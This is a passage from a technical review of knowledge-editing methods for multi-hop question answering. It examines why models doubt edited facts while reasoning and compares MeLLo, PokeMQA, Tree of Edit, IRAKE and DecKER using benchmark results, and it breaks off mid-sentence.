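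*That's Deprecated!* (2025) cites experiments by Jin and colleagues in which disabling "memory heads" or "context heads" changed how a model reacted to a conflict. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later findings by Li and colleagues that such heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions isn't the sum of their separate effects. So there is probably no fixed set of heads that one could disable to remove the doubt.

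These experiments test only the next token after a short prompt. In a long chain of reasoning, the model has written most of the recent text itself, and the token that starts a derailment may be the "Is" of "Is Angri the correct capital?" rather than "Angri" or "London". Copying and recall plausibly compete at each such point, but the experiments don't show this.

*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it tests models that reason at length. The researchers trained a wrong answer into a model's memory, added a false hint to the end of its reasoning, such as "a reliable expert suggests the answer is B", or did both. Either change could alter the final answer. When the trained answer and the hint pointed to different wrong options, models sometimes gave the trained answer and sometimes the hinted one. In one eight-billion-parameter model, on mathematics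 and logic questions, the activity of attention heads in layers 12 to 16 best predicted which answer the model gave. The questions came from multiple-choice exams and involved no edited facts, but the results show that stored answers can compete with written reasoning as well as with a prompt.

### How writing out reasoning can amplify doubt

A model that answers directly has to choose between "Angri" and "London" once. A model that reasons first may mention the United Kingdom, its capital and its cities many times on the way, and at each mention the stored association has another chance to return. If the chance is 2% per mention and the mentions are independent, then over 20 mentions the chance that it returns at least once is

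$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33.$$

The numbers are invented, and mentions in a real trace are not independent, but a rate too low to notice in direct answers could matter in a long trace.

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between objective and effective conflicts. An objective conflict exists whenever the input contradicts what the model learned. It becomes an effective conflict only once the model's internal state reflects it during reasoning. The edit about Angri creates an objective conflict as soon as it enters the prompt, but whether and when that conflict becomes effective depends on what the model writes next.

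Once the model has written "London", or a question about whether Angri is right, those words become part of the input for everything that follows, and the edit is no longer the only statement on the matter. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, adding a passage that agreed with the model's memory raised ChatGPT's memorization ratio from about 4% to 43%. A sentence the model writes itself is shorter than such a passage but may have a similar effect. A written question also tends to be followed by an answer, and in most text a model has learned from, the answer to a question about the British capital is London.

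The most direct evidence comes from *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), which trained new facts into models' weights. The models answered some questions correctly when they responded immediately but incorrectly when they reasoned first. In these cases, the model recalled the new fact while reasoning, labelled it "fictional", and reverted to what it had learned before. The paper attributes this to implausible edits, such as one that makes Swedish the official language of Japan. Accuracy did not drop this way in models that no longer produced long reasoning, and it dropped less in Llama 3.1, whose reasoning traces were shorter.

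The amplification account predicts this pattern, which was observed with edited facts. However, the evidence comes from an analysis of selected failures, and the models with shorter traces also differed in other ways. The edits were in the weights, so the result may differ for edits in a prompt. Written reasoning does not always hurt accuracy. It slightly improved GPT-J's accuracy after MEMIT edits, presumably because the benefit of spelling out the hops outweighed the harm from renewed doubt.

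Feng and colleagues found that giving a model updated facts for a multi-step problem can make it perform worse than giving it none, and that performance drops further as the number of facts grows. This could be because each added fact is another one the model may doubt. But added facts also make the prompt longer and give the model more to combine, and the finding doesn't show which of these causes the drop.

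### Testing the amplification account

Four other lines of work are relevant to parts of this account, but only one uses edited text, and none measures doubt about an edited fact.

There is strong evidence that the text a model has already written steers what it writes next. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, took passages for multi-hop questions and made an edited version of each that led to a different answer. They let a model reason from one version, then swapped in the other and had it answer straight after its existing reasoning. Every model they tested this way repeated the outdated conclusion in 66% to 87% of conflicts. Adding an instruction to check the reasoning against the evidence did not help. Qwen3-14B followed its old conclusion in 72.2% of conflicts without the instruction and 73.6% with it.

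A model doubts an edited fact partly because of where the fact appears in the text. When Li and colleagues sent the reasoning and the evidence in a separate request, with the evidence last, models followed the evidence 30 to 61 percentage points more often. The order of the two texts accounted for most of the gain in two of the three models compared this way. In an unbroken chain of thought, the model's own words are always the latest text, so a doubt it has just written has the favoured position over the earlier edited fact.

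Models also kept to the old reasoning more often when it stated the original, true answer. That suggests stored knowledge and written text reinforce each other when they agree, though some edited passages may still have hinted at the original answer. But Li and colleagues tested a passage against a finished conclusion, which is a stronger statement than a doubt, and they didn't count expressions of doubt. By the same logic, a model that has once recorded "Angri" as settled in its reasoning ought to keep to it just as firmly.

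Models often fail to reject false claims planted in a question. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, wrote questions about internet protocol documents with about three false claims in each. Of 863 questions, models consistently rejected the errors in 92 and consistently gave false answers in 484. The remaining third fit neither category, so the rejection rate was 11% of all questions, or 16% of those with a consistent outcome.

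In the reasoning behind the false answers, models rejected 45% of the planted claims and corrected another 29%, but still gave final answers that suited the question. These traces contained an average of 7.1 explicit reflections, compared with 4.4 in correct answers to questions without planted errors. More reflection can therefore accompany more deference to the prompt, whereas in the London example it leads the model back to its original answer. A likely reason is that few models know protocol documents as well as they know capitals, so they have little stored knowledge to return to when they reflect. The comparison also doesn't show whether reflection caused the errors or harder questions led to both.

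Lu and colleagues then altered claims inside the chains. Changes near the start affected later reasoning more than changes near the end, as expected if each step builds on the text before it. But correcting a claim reversed a false final answer in only 22.5% of cases. Deleting a single expression of doubt might also have little effect if the model has already based later steps on that doubt.

Written reasoning made no clear difference in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025), which tested GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers gave the models an assumption about cause and effect, then asked a yes-or-no question that combined it with ordinary knowledge. The models scored 90% or more when the assumption agreed with what they knew, but when it contradicted their knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate for guessing, with or without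 step-by-step reasoning. Since direct answers were already at chance, the test left little room for reasoning to make things worse. The premises were hypothetical causes, not edits to recorded facts, but the task resembles a multi-hop edit because a model must override one thing it knows and keep using the rest.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, changed the model's doubt directly by altering its activations. One trained network turned an activation into a text description that included a prediction of what the model would write next, and another turned text back into an activation. Vitenko changed the prediction to either a double-check or the next step of the solution, then added the resulting difference in activations to the model's state once, at a paragraph break.

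| Change to the activation | Next paragraph opens with doubt, ordinary breaks (%) | Same, breaks just before "Wait" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 96.5 |
| Towards doubt | 35.1 | 96.7 |
| Towards continuing | 6.5 | 74.2 |
| Random, same size | 6.5 | 94.1 |

The random change did not raise doubt at either kind of break, so the rise from 8.8% to 35.1% depends on the content of the edit, not on the disturbance. An internal state of doubt therefore comes before the words that express it and helps cause them. The model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the problems were all mathematical and involved no edited facts.

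Vitenko also found that the model tended to start doubting once it had an answer, whether or not the answer was right. The two PokeMQA traces described earlier follow the same pattern. In mathematics, this did little harm. The answer was already right before 42.6% of the doubting paragraphs, and in 97% of those cases the check left it unchanged. Suppressing most of the doubt lowered this model's accuracy by about one percentage point on easy problems and seven on competition problems, which suggests that some checks were useful.

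The same habit of checking may become a fault when a fact has been edited. A model can check a sum by working it out again, and it will get the same result if the sum was right. But when it is given the edited fact that Angri is the British capital, it has little to check this against besides its parametric knowledge, which the edit contradicts. Even a careful check will therefore tend to return "London".

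### Whether the doubt is a malfunction

A model has good reason to question the statement that the British capital is Angri. The statement is false, and it usually arrives without a source or date, so the model can't tell whether it reflects a recent change, a mistake or a hoax. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024) treats editing as a form of belief revision, the long-standing philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs in response to new information. On this view, the right response to an edit depends on everything else the agent believes.

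Bayes' rule makes the case for doubt precise. Let $F$ be the edited fact and $s$ the sentence that states it. Then

$$\frac{P(F \mid s)}{P(\neg F \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid F)}{P(s \mid \neg F)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)}.$$

Suppose the odds against Angri being the capital are a million to one before the model reads the sentence, and the sentence is a thousand times likelier to appear if it is true than if it is false. After the model reads it, the odds are still a thousand to one against. Wu and colleagues observed behaviour that roughly matches this calculation: models resist implausible values and defer to the text when they are unsure. A user would want a model to treat a drug dose in a retrieved document this way.

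Developers may also have trained models to doubt such facts. Yamin and colleagues suggest that training which rewards factual answers makes models rely on their internal knowledge even when a premise explicitly contradicts it. Small models that they trained from scratch, without this stage, made the opposite error after fine-tuning on counterfactual questions. They tended to repeat the entity in the premise even when it was irrelevant. The suggestion is plausible, but the small models also differed from commercial ones in almost every other respect.

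However, a user who states a premise such as "the capital of the United Kingdom is Angri" before a question usually wants to know what follows from it, and isn't offering evidence that it's true. If $F$ is the stated fact and $A$ is an answer, the user is asking for $P(A \mid F)$, the probability of $A$ given that $F$ holds, so it doesn't matter how unlikely $F$ was to begin with. Similarly, a maintainer who puts a real update into an edit memory has already decided that the fact is true. In both cases, a model that rejects the fact fails to answer the question it was asked.

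I find no fault in that reply as far as it goes, but a model has to recognise which situation it is in.

A retrieved sentence looks the same whether it is a stipulation, an update or an error. Telling the model in the prompt to rely on the retrieved text is not always enough. Xie and colleagues gave models this instruction with clumsy passages, and the models kept their old answers.

The reply also leaves open what else should change along with the edit. In the WALL-E question, the correct answer under the benchmark requires a model to accept James Watt as the film's creator but still use Watt's real employer. But Watt died in 1819. If he created a film released in 2008, much of the model's other information about him must be wrong, and his most likely employer is Pixar. A model that reasoned this way would answer "Emeryville" and score zero. MQuAKE's answer key changes only the listed facts,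 which is sensible for a test, but a model can't infer that rule from the edit alone.

Yamin and colleagues' questions have the same difficulty. One premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the model must say whether excessive rain helps cacti grow. The intended reasoning is that more desert means more cacti, but a careful reader might object that a desert with excessive rain would not suit cacti. Some errors on such questions may be disagreements about how much follows from a premise.

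Even when a model has reason to doubt an edited fact, it shouldn't mix edited and real facts in the same chain of reasoning. In the *American Ninja Warrior* question, "Washington, D.C." is true and "Angri" follows from the premises, but "London" is correct on neither basis. A model that doubts the edit could still finish the chain as instructed and add that the United Kingdom's real capital is London. This would help both a user exploring a hypothetical and one whose edit memory contains a mistake.

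## Guiding the model with atomic questions instead of facts

Keeping an edited fact out of the prompt while the model works out its next step makes the model less likely to doubt the fact. In IRAKE, Liu and colleagues use atomic questions instead. When the model needs the British capital, the prompt contains "What is the capital of the United Kingdom?", and the edited answer, "Angri", appears only afterwards.

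IRAKE extends a line of methods that began with MeLLo. Several later methods stopped using the language model for a task because it did that task badly.

### Checking answers against the memory

MeLLo uses a single prompt to have the model split the question, answer each part and check each answer against the edit that the retriever returns. The prompt includes four worked examples that show the format.

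In a simplified example from Zhong and colleagues, the question is what the capital is of the country where Ivanka Trump's spouse holds citizenship. The model names Jared Kushner, and the retriever returns a sentence about David Cameron's marriage, which the model has to disregard as irrelevant. The model next gives Kushner's country as the United States. The retriever returns an edit that makes him a citizen of Canada, and the model has to detect the contradiction and change its answer to Canada. The model then answers "Ottawa", and the retriever returns an edit that makes Seattle the capital of the United States, which is also irrelevant.

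The retriever returns a sentence at every step, whether or not an edit applies, so the model has to plan while also judging whether each sentence is relevant and contradicts its own answer. *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can fail. A model is asked which country the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* came from. It names Mozart as the author, and the retriever returns a sentence saying that Saint-Exupéry wrote *The Little Prince*. The model wrongly decides that the two conflict, takes Saint-Exupéry as the author, and answers "France".

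MeLLo also has the model write its old answer before it sees the edit. In the running example, the model would write that the capital of the United Kingdom is London before reading that it is Angri. Since a model's earlier text influences what it writes next, this order may make the old answer harder to replace.

*PokeMQA* identifies two other problems with the combined prompt. A few examples are not enough for the model to learn to judge contradictions well, and the instructions for that task make it worse at splitting the question. PokeMQA therefore leaves splitting and answering to the language model and moves the check to a separate detector made of two small trained classifiers.

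The detector takes a stored edit, written as a sentence $t$, and a subquestion $q$, and estimates the probability $g(t, q)$ that the edit answers the subquestion. Each classifier learns from matching pairs $(t_i, q_i)$ and random mismatches $(t_i, q_n)$ by minimising

$$L = -\log g(t_i, q_i) - \mathbb{E}_{q_n}\big[\log(1 - g(t_i, q_n))\big].$$

The first term is small when a matching pair gets a high probability, and the second is small when mismatched pairs get a low one. One classifier embeds the two texts separately, which makes it fast enough to discard most of the edits in a large memory. The other processes the two texts together and chooses among the few edits that remain. If an edit fits, the system adds its sentence to the prompt and the model answers from it. Otherwise the model answers from its parametric knowledge.

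With GPT-3.5 and one case's edits in memory, PokeMQA raised multi-hop accuracy from MeLLo's 57.43% to 67.27% and hop-wise accuracy from 28.80% to 56.37%. The gain in hop-wise accuracy is more informative because MeLLo can reach correct answers through shortcuts. On real updates with Llama 2 7B, MeLLo answered 97.7% of cases correctly but followed the correct reasoning path in only 0.21%.

To measure how much the separation itself contributed, *PokeMQA* compared the two methods using the same memory search. It gave MeLLo PokeMQA's first classifier as a retriever. It also removed PokeMQA's second classifier and the short description of the main entity ("Messi, a human") that PokeMQA normally adds to the question. Hop-wise accuracy was 29.53% for the modified MeLLo and 49.00% for the reduced PokeMQA. With all the edits in memory, it was 21.20% and 29.93%. *PokeMQA* credits the difference to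 separation alone. But the modified MeLLo still showed the model a fact at every step, so some of the gain may come from showing the model fewer irrelevant edits.

PokeMQA also outperforms MeLLo on NEXUS, a newer benchmark that combines counterfactual edits with facts about invented places. *MIRAGE* (Xu, Hao et al., 2026) tested both methods with Llama 2 7B and found hop-wise accuracy of 28.86% for PokeMQA and 9.87% for MeLLo. Even with GPT-4o, a much stronger model, PokeMQA still answered only 52.15% of the NEXUS questions correctly.

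### Several subquestions and an outside observer

PokeMQA still follows a single chain, so one bad subquestion can spoil every later step. Guo and colleagues propose Tree of Edit, in which the model writes three subquestions at each step. The system answers each one, checks the answer against the memory, and scores the result for relevance and usefulness. It then continues from the two best. Once enough paths have led to an answer, it takes the answer from the path with the highest average score.

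Tree of Edit also uses a separate observer, instead of the language model, to judge conflicts. Guo and colleagues were concerned about confirmation bias, a model's tendency to favour information that matches its parametric knowledge. The observer is an existing natural language inference classifier, which labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or being neutral towards it. The system keeps the model's own answer only when "neutral" is the most probable label, and otherwise uses the retrieved edit. For the *Figaro* question, a sentence about *The Little Prince* should be labelled neutral, so the system would keep Mozart as the answer.

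On MQuAKE-CF with Llama 3 8B, Tree of Edit answered 53.1% of questions correctly, compared with 34.0% for PokeMQA and 30.4% for MeLLo. With only one subquestion per step, it reached 42.0%, so branching adds about 11 points. On one processor, Tree of Edit takes two to three times as long as single-chain methods.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the observer with language models:

| Judge of conflict | Judgements correct (%) | Accuracy on MQuAKE-CF (%) | Seconds per judgement |
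|---|---|---|---|
| Inference classifier | 92.0 | 53.1 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.5 | 51.8 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.0 | 49.9 | 8.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 38.1 | 4.25 |

When Llama 3 8B judged its own answers, accuracy fell by 15 points. This is consistent with confirmation bias but doesn't establish it, because GPT-4o-mini also has parametric knowledge and judged almost as well as the classifier. A small model may instead be poor at comparing two sentences, the first of the two problems that *PokeMQA* identified.

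### How a reasonable subquestion can miss an edit

MeLLo, PokeMQA and Tree of Edit all search the memory with subquestions that the model writes without access to the memory's contents. If a subquestion divides the problem in a different place from the edit, even a good retriever may find no matching edit, which results in edit skipping. Liu and colleagues attribute edit skipping mainly to a mismatch in granularity, the size of the step that a question or fact covers.

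The earlier First Lady subquestion is too coarse. Suppose an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and the full question is where the current First Lady was born. The memory has no entry about the First Lady, so the model answers "Jill Biden" and then looks up the wrong person's birthplace.

A subquestion can also be too fine-grained. Another edit changes the country where *Danse Macabre* originated from the United States to France, and the question asks for the political leader of that country. The model begins by asking who wrote *Danse Macabre*. Nothing in memory concerns the composer, so the search misses the edit to the country. The model might still reach France because the composer, Camille Saint-Saëns, was French, but it would not have used the edit.

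Both subquestions are reasonable, and a person without access to the memory might well ask either one. Some questions are also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues give the example "Who is the successor of Tarja Turunen?", which could refer to the band's next lead singer or to a successor in the same musical genre.

*Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) describes a similar fallback in methods that keep edits in a knowledge graph. When retrieval fails, these methods often let the model answer from its unedited knowledge, and its answer can contradict the edit.

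Checking the plan for logical errors wouldn't necessarily help. Simon and Ewetz's CHECK system does this by treating a reasoning chain like source code and looking for semantic errors before running it. It revises faulty chains, partly by prompting the model again with more randomness, and it improved accuracy by an average of 22.8% over five earlier systems. But the chain that begins with the composer of *Danse Macabre* makes sense, and only someone who knows what is in the memory can see that it will miss the edit.

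### How IRAKE chooses a subquestion

IRAKE searches the memory before and after the model writes its subquestion. For every edit, the memory stores the edited fact and its atomic question. In the *American Ninja Warrior* question, suppose the memory contains the two edits from the worked example among thousands of others.

The first search is deliberately coarse. It compares the whole question with the stored edits and returns the three most similar, with no minimum score. It might return the edit to the show's origin, the edit to the British capital, and an unrelated edit about another television programme.

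The model then reads the three candidates and returns the number of the one that would best help with the next step, or 0 if none would. The prompt lets it choose an edit that bears directly on the question, or one whose structure or wording only suggests how to divide the question. In this example, the model should choose the edit to the show's origin. If it returns 0, it writes the next subquestion without a hint.

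The prompt for the subquestion includes the atomic question of the chosen edit but leaves out the edited fact. In this case the hint is "Which country was American Ninja Warrior created in?", labeled as a reference for the next subquestion. The model isn't meant to copy it blindly. In one of the prompt's examples, the reference is about which company produced the Volvo P1800, while the question is about the iPhone 5, so the model's subquestion keeps the relation and changes the product. A hint can therefore be useful even when it comes from an edit to a different entity.

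Using the hint, the model writes its subquestion, such as "In which country did American Ninja Warrior originate?" The system then searches the memory again, this time with PokeMQA's more precise two-stage detector. It finds the edited fact that the show was created in the United Kingdom, and the model uses this as its answer.

The next edit concerns the British capital. Searching with the original question again might miss this edit because the question doesn't mention the United Kingdom. The model therefore uses the answer it has just obtained to rewrite the question as "What is the capital of the United Kingdom?" The rewriting prompt includes a warning that the answer may conflict with the model's internal knowledge and an instruction to follow the answer anyway.

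The second round starts from the rewritten question. The coarse search returns the edit to the capital, the model selects it, and the hint is again "What is the capital of the United Kingdom?" The subquestion repeats the hint almost word for word. The precise search then returns the statement that the capital of the United Kingdom is Angri. If the model accepts this statement, the final answer is "Angri".

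The same procedure turns the overly broad First Lady step into one the memory can answer, because the hint is a question about who the president is. Liu and colleagues show that it also corrects the earlier Los Angeles example, in which the model using PokeMQA generated a question about the city's state. With IRAKE, the hint was a question about which continent Los Angeles is on, and the model reached the answer "Asia".

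### Solved cases and backtracking

Besides the hint from a single edit, IRAKE can show the model how it solved a similar question. Its library contains 500 solved cases from a training set. Before the model starts on a question $Q$, the system looks for the most similar question in the library $\mathcal{M}$,

$$Q_* = \underset{Q_i \in \mathcal{M},\; \text{sim}(Q, Q_i) \ge \theta}{\arg\max}\; \text{sim}(Q, Q_i),$$

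where $\text{sim}$ measures closeness in meaning and $\theta$ is a threshold of 0.80. If a question passes the threshold, its full solution goes into the prompt. For the First Lady question, this could be a solved question about the birthplace of the "American First Son", whose first subquestion asks who the president is.

Hints can also mislead. For the *Danse Macabre* question, the coarse search may return an edit about who wrote *Danse Russe*. The hint "Who wrote Danse Russe?" then encourages the subquestion about the composer, which misses the edit to the country. Each time IRAKE uses a hint, it therefore also saves a state without the hint. If the subquestion generated with the hint leads to an edited fact, IRAKE discards the saved states. If any saved states remain when the model gives a final answer, no hint since the last successful search has led to an edit, so IRAKE returns to a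 saved state and continues without the hint.

This rule can also trigger backtracking when nothing has gone wrong. For example, a question may need an edited fact at its first hop and an ordinary one at its second. If the model received a hint for the second hop, a saved state will remain even though there was no edit to find. Backtracking then takes extra time and can introduce an error into a correct chain.

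### Atomic questions compared with edited facts

Liu and colleagues write IRAKE's hints as questions without answers because an edited fact often contradicts what the model learned in training. They argue that using the fact as a hint "may amplify the doubts of the model during the reasoning process" and so lead to large deviations. The simplest explanation for the hints, that they reduce edit skipping, doesn't account for leaving out the answer, since an edited fact could reduce skipping just as well.

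They tested the choice by running IRAKE with atomic questions, with edited facts, and with neither. All percentages below are for Llama 3 8B, with the edits from every case stored in memory.

| Hint | Accuracy, MQuAKE-2002 | Hop-wise, MQuAKE-2002 | Accuracy, MQuAKE-hard | Hop-wise, MQuAKE-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.10 | 31.46 | 33.96 | 30.70 |
| Edited fact | 50.20 | 36.96 | 37.53 | 32.63 |
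| Atomic question | 55.24 | 44.80 | 40.79 | 35.90 |

Atomic questions did best on every measure, but giving the model edited facts as hints also beat giving it no hint on every measure. The guidance from those facts therefore outweighed any doubt they caused. On MQuAKE-2002, edited facts raised accuracy by 8.10 points over no hint, while atomic questions raised it by 13.14.

The pattern is different for hop-wise accuracy. Guiding the model with facts raised it by 5.50 points, and using questions instead added another 7.84. Hiding the answer did more to keep the model on the correct path than to help it reach the right conclusion, as we would expect if contradictory facts cause deviations.

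The difference between the two kinds of hint is clearer on MQuAKE-2002 than on MQuAKE-hard. On MQuAKE-2002, the difference is 5.04 points of accuracy, or about 101 cases. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, its standard error is about 1.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. On MQuAKE-hard, the difference is 3.26 points, or only 14 cases, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. Both runs used the same questions, so comparing them case by case could be more precise.

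Sampling error may not be the only source of variation. Without hints from edits, IRAKE scored 43.40% when the memory held edits from one case and 48.50% when it held edits from 100. A larger memory should make retrieval harder, and the paper doesn't explain why the score rose. The rise is as large as the gap in scores between guiding the model with facts and with questions, so I would want the comparison repeated, preferably with another model.

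### Whether hiding the answer or asking a question helps

Even if the gap is real, it may mostly reflect the form of the guidance rather than doubt. The model has to write a question at this point, and it can often reuse an atomic question almost unchanged. Given a statement such as "The capital of the United Kingdom is Angri", it first has to work out which question the statement answers.

A third possibility is that an edited fact reveals an answer too early. A model that has already read "Angri" may skip the step of finding the capital and go straight to the final answer. That answer could be right even with a step missing, which would lower hop-wise accuracy more than multi-hop accuracy.

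The three explanations predict different results for hints that Liu and colleagues did not test. A masked fact, such as "The capital of the United Kingdom is ___", hides the answer without asking a question. A true fact, such as "The capital of the United Kingdom is London", gives an answer that doesn't conflict with the model's internal knowledge. Testing true facts would require a run with the original facts in memory, scored against the original answers.

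| Hint | Has the form of a question | Shows the answer | Conflicts with parametric knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic question | Yes | No | No |
| Edited fact | No | Yes | Yes |
| Masked fact | No | No | No |
| True fact | No | Yes | No |

If conflict is the main problem, masked facts and true facts should both work about as well as atomic questions. If the form of the hint matters most, both should do worse than atomic questions. If the problem is that the hint gives away the answer, masked facts should do well and true facts badly. Without tests of masked and true facts, the comparison supports using atomic questions much more strongly than it supports the reason given for using them.

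Xu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the form of the steps matters. One component of their system, MIRAGE, repairs malformed reasoning, such as a repeated subquestion or a chain that stops too soon. Another chooses between parametric knowledge and retrieved text when an answer doesn't seem to fit its subquestion. With GPT-3.5 and one edit on MQuAKE-CF, accuracy was 61.28% without either component. Repairing the steps alone raised it to 67.94%, and choosing between sources alone raised it to 64.01%.

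A better way of resolving conflicts could probably improve on the second figure. MIRAGE's rule uses the model's own knowledge when the model is confident in an answer, so it can keep the old answer, such as "London", even when the fact has been edited.

### How much each part of IRAKE contributes

Liu and colleagues removed the parts of IRAKE one at a time, again using Llama 3 8B with all the edits in memory. Each pair of numbers gives multi-hop accuracy and hop-wise accuracy in per cent.

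| Version | MQuAKE-2002 | MQuAKE-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.24 / 44.80 | 40.79 / 35.90 |
| Without hints from edits | 42.10 / 31.46 | 33.96 / 30.70 |
| Without solved cases | 51.59 / 37.95 | 37.06 / 32.40 |
| Without backtracking | 54.12 / 43.20 | 39.30 / 34.10 |

The hints contribute most, and they bring more of the required edits into the reasoning, as intended. In the 411 four-hop cases of MQuAKE-2002 that have an edit in a middle hop, hints raised the share of required edits found from 47.64% to 56.71% and accuracy from 33.09% to 43.79%. Edits in a middle hop are hard to find from the original question because it doesn't name the entities in the middle of the chain.

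More candidates in the coarse search don't always help. With one candidate, the search found 46.69% of the required edits, and the model then correctly chose whether to use the candidate 86.32% of the time. With five, the search found 67.47%, but the model chose the right edit, or correctly chose none, only 75.89% of the time. Final accuracy was highest with three candidates, at 55.24%, compared with 51.09% for one and 54.02% for five. The model's ability to choose therefore also limits accuracy, and a stronger model might benefit from a longer list.

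The gain from solved cases needs more caution. Even a randomly chosen case raised accuracy slightly, from 51.59% to 52.60%, and the most similar case raised it to 55.24%. However, the training set has 9,218 cases, which is the size of the whole of MQuAKE-CF, and MQuAKE-2002 comes from that same collection. Unless Liu and colleagues removed the test cases first, a random sample of 500 would include about

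$$500 \times \frac{2002}{9218} \approx 109$$

of them, or 5.4% of the test set. For those questions, the most similar solved case would be the question itself, complete with its answer. That would be enough to account for the whole gain from solved cases, which is about 73 questions. It wouldn't by itself explain the benefit of hints, because the version without them kept the library.

### Results and costs against earlier methods

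IRAKE did better than MeLLo and PokeMQA on all three models Liu and colleagues tested. The table again gives multi-hop and hop-wise accuracy in per cent, measured with all the edits in memory.

| Model | Method | MQuAKE-2002 | MQuAKE-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MeLLo | 14.33 / 7.30 | 4.60 / 0.20 |
| | PokeMQA | 36.81 / 24.97 | 27.16 / 17.14 |
| | IRAKE | 55.24 / 44.80 | 40.79 / 35.90 |
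| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MeLLo | 34.86 / 22.27 | 6.29 / 1.39 |
| | PokeMQA | 44.78 / 33.76 | 29.83 / 23.76 |
| | IRAKE | 50.51 / 38.81 | 40.09 / 27.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MeLLo | 17.20 / 5.40 | 4.70 / 0.40 |
| | PokeMQA | 34.73 / 23.77 | 26.15 / 15.03 |
| | IRAKE | 46.75 / 42.11 | 32.13 / 24.71 |

IRAKE's lead over PokeMQA on MQuAKE-2002 ranges from about 6 points with DeepSeek-V2-Lite to 18 with Llama 3 8B. Removing the hints eliminates 13 of those 18 points. All the detailed tests of IRAKE's parts used Llama 3 8B, so they probably show the hints at their most useful.

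None of the published results covered here compares IRAKE directly with Tree of Edit. With Llama 3 8B, IRAKE scored 55.24% and Tree of Edit scored 53.1%, but the tests used different selections of questions. The two methods could work together, for instance by giving each branch of the tree a hint from a different edit.

IRAKE is slower than the single-chain methods because each round adds a search, a choice among candidates and a rewritten question.

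| Method | Seconds per case, MQuAKE-2002 | Seconds per case, MQuAKE-hard | Input tokens per round | Output tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 7.2 | 8.5 | 756 | 172 |
| PokeMQA | 5.4 | 6.6 | 589 | 92 |
| IRAKE | 14.6 | 18.3 | 1,859 | 84 |

Compared with PokeMQA, IRAKE takes about 2.7 times as long on MQuAKE-2002, processes about three times as much text per round, and generates slightly less. Storing an atomic question with each edit increases the memory from 23,540 to 44,539 tokens, and the solved cases take up another 46,036. The extra space is trivial for a store of this size, and the main overhead is the additional calls to the model. To reduce it while keeping most of the benefit, a user could reasonably start by leaving out backtracking, which adds only about one point of accuracy.

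### What happens when the edited answer appears

With an atomic question as the hint, the model writes a subquestion without seeing the edited answer, but it still needs that answer to continue. In the running example, "Angri" enters the text as soon as the precise search succeeds. The model's output can then dispute it, just as it could have disputed a hint that stated the fact. Liu and colleagues recorded hundreds of expressions of doubt with atomic questions as hints, so hiding the answer at one stage doesn't prevent all doubt.

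The edited answer may also reach the model earlier, though in a separate call. The prompt for choosing among the three candidates calls them "pieces of knowledge", which suggests that it includes the edited facts themselves. The model replies with only a number, so any conflict with its internal knowledge at this stage can't carry over into the text of the next step. The conflict could still affect the choice, for example by making the model return 0 for an implausible edit.

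In a longer chain, edits from earlier rounds can also interfere with each new hint, because the prompt for writing subquestions keeps the previous subquestions and their answers. By the fourth hop of a question from MQuAKE-hard, the prompt can contain three edited statements that may all contradict the model's internal knowledge, and the new hint keeps only the fourth edited fact out of the prompt.

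Rewriting the question avoids part of this problem. "What is the capital of the United Kingdom?" uses the result of the first edit without repeating the disputed claim about *American Ninja Warrior*. But IRAKE uses the rewritten question only to search for the next edit and choose a hint. When the model writes its next subquestion, its context still includes the original question and the earlier answers. A variant that passed on only the rewritten question would remove the contradictory statements from the context and would be easy to test.

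A hint can't prevent errors after the final hop, where both PokeMQA traces described earlier went wrong. IRAKE builds its path one step at a time, so it has no complete plan that a program could use to determine when to stop the model.

Counting the model's doubts separately before and after each edited answer appears would show whether atomic questions prevent doubts or only delay them. Liu and colleagues report one total per model, and only for runs with atomic questions. If most doubts come after the answer, better hints will do little to reduce them, and it would make more sense to finish the plan before showing the model any edited facts, as Wang and colleagues do in DecKER.

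## Planning before the facts are shown, or rewriting a finished chain

DecKER has the model write a complete plan before any edited fact enters the prompt. A program then fills in the facts one at a time, so the model never has to write a statement such as "The capital of the United Kingdom is Angri". EditCoT, an earlier method from an overlapping group of researchers, lets the model finish its chain of reasoning using its internal knowledge. A second model then rewrites the chain wherever an edit contradicts it.

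### A plan with blanks

In DecKER, Wang and colleagues show the model five worked examples and ask it to list the reasoning steps without naming any entity that the question doesn't mention. A numbered blank takes the place of each missing entity, and the same number always stands for the same entity. For the running question, the plan would be:

1. American Ninja Warrior originated in the country of (blank 1).
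2. The capital of (blank 1) is (answer).

The model also labels each blank with a type, here a country and a city. The types matter because the model later works on each step without seeing the rest of the plan. One of the prompt's examples is "Club Nouveau originated from" followed by a blank, which either a city or a country could fill.

The ban on new entities also makes the plan include steps that an ordinary chain of thought can leave out. On the iOS 9 question, the model's ordinary chain of thought began with the chief executive of Apple and never stated who developed iOS 9, so an edit to the developer had no step to match. DecKER's plan for the same question begins "The developer of iOS 9 is", followed by a blank.

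### Filling the blanks

The program takes the steps in order. It removes the blank from the step, adds the entity it filled in most recently, and searches the edit memory with the resulting text. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two best matches and $S$ is the retrieval score, the program checks two conditions:

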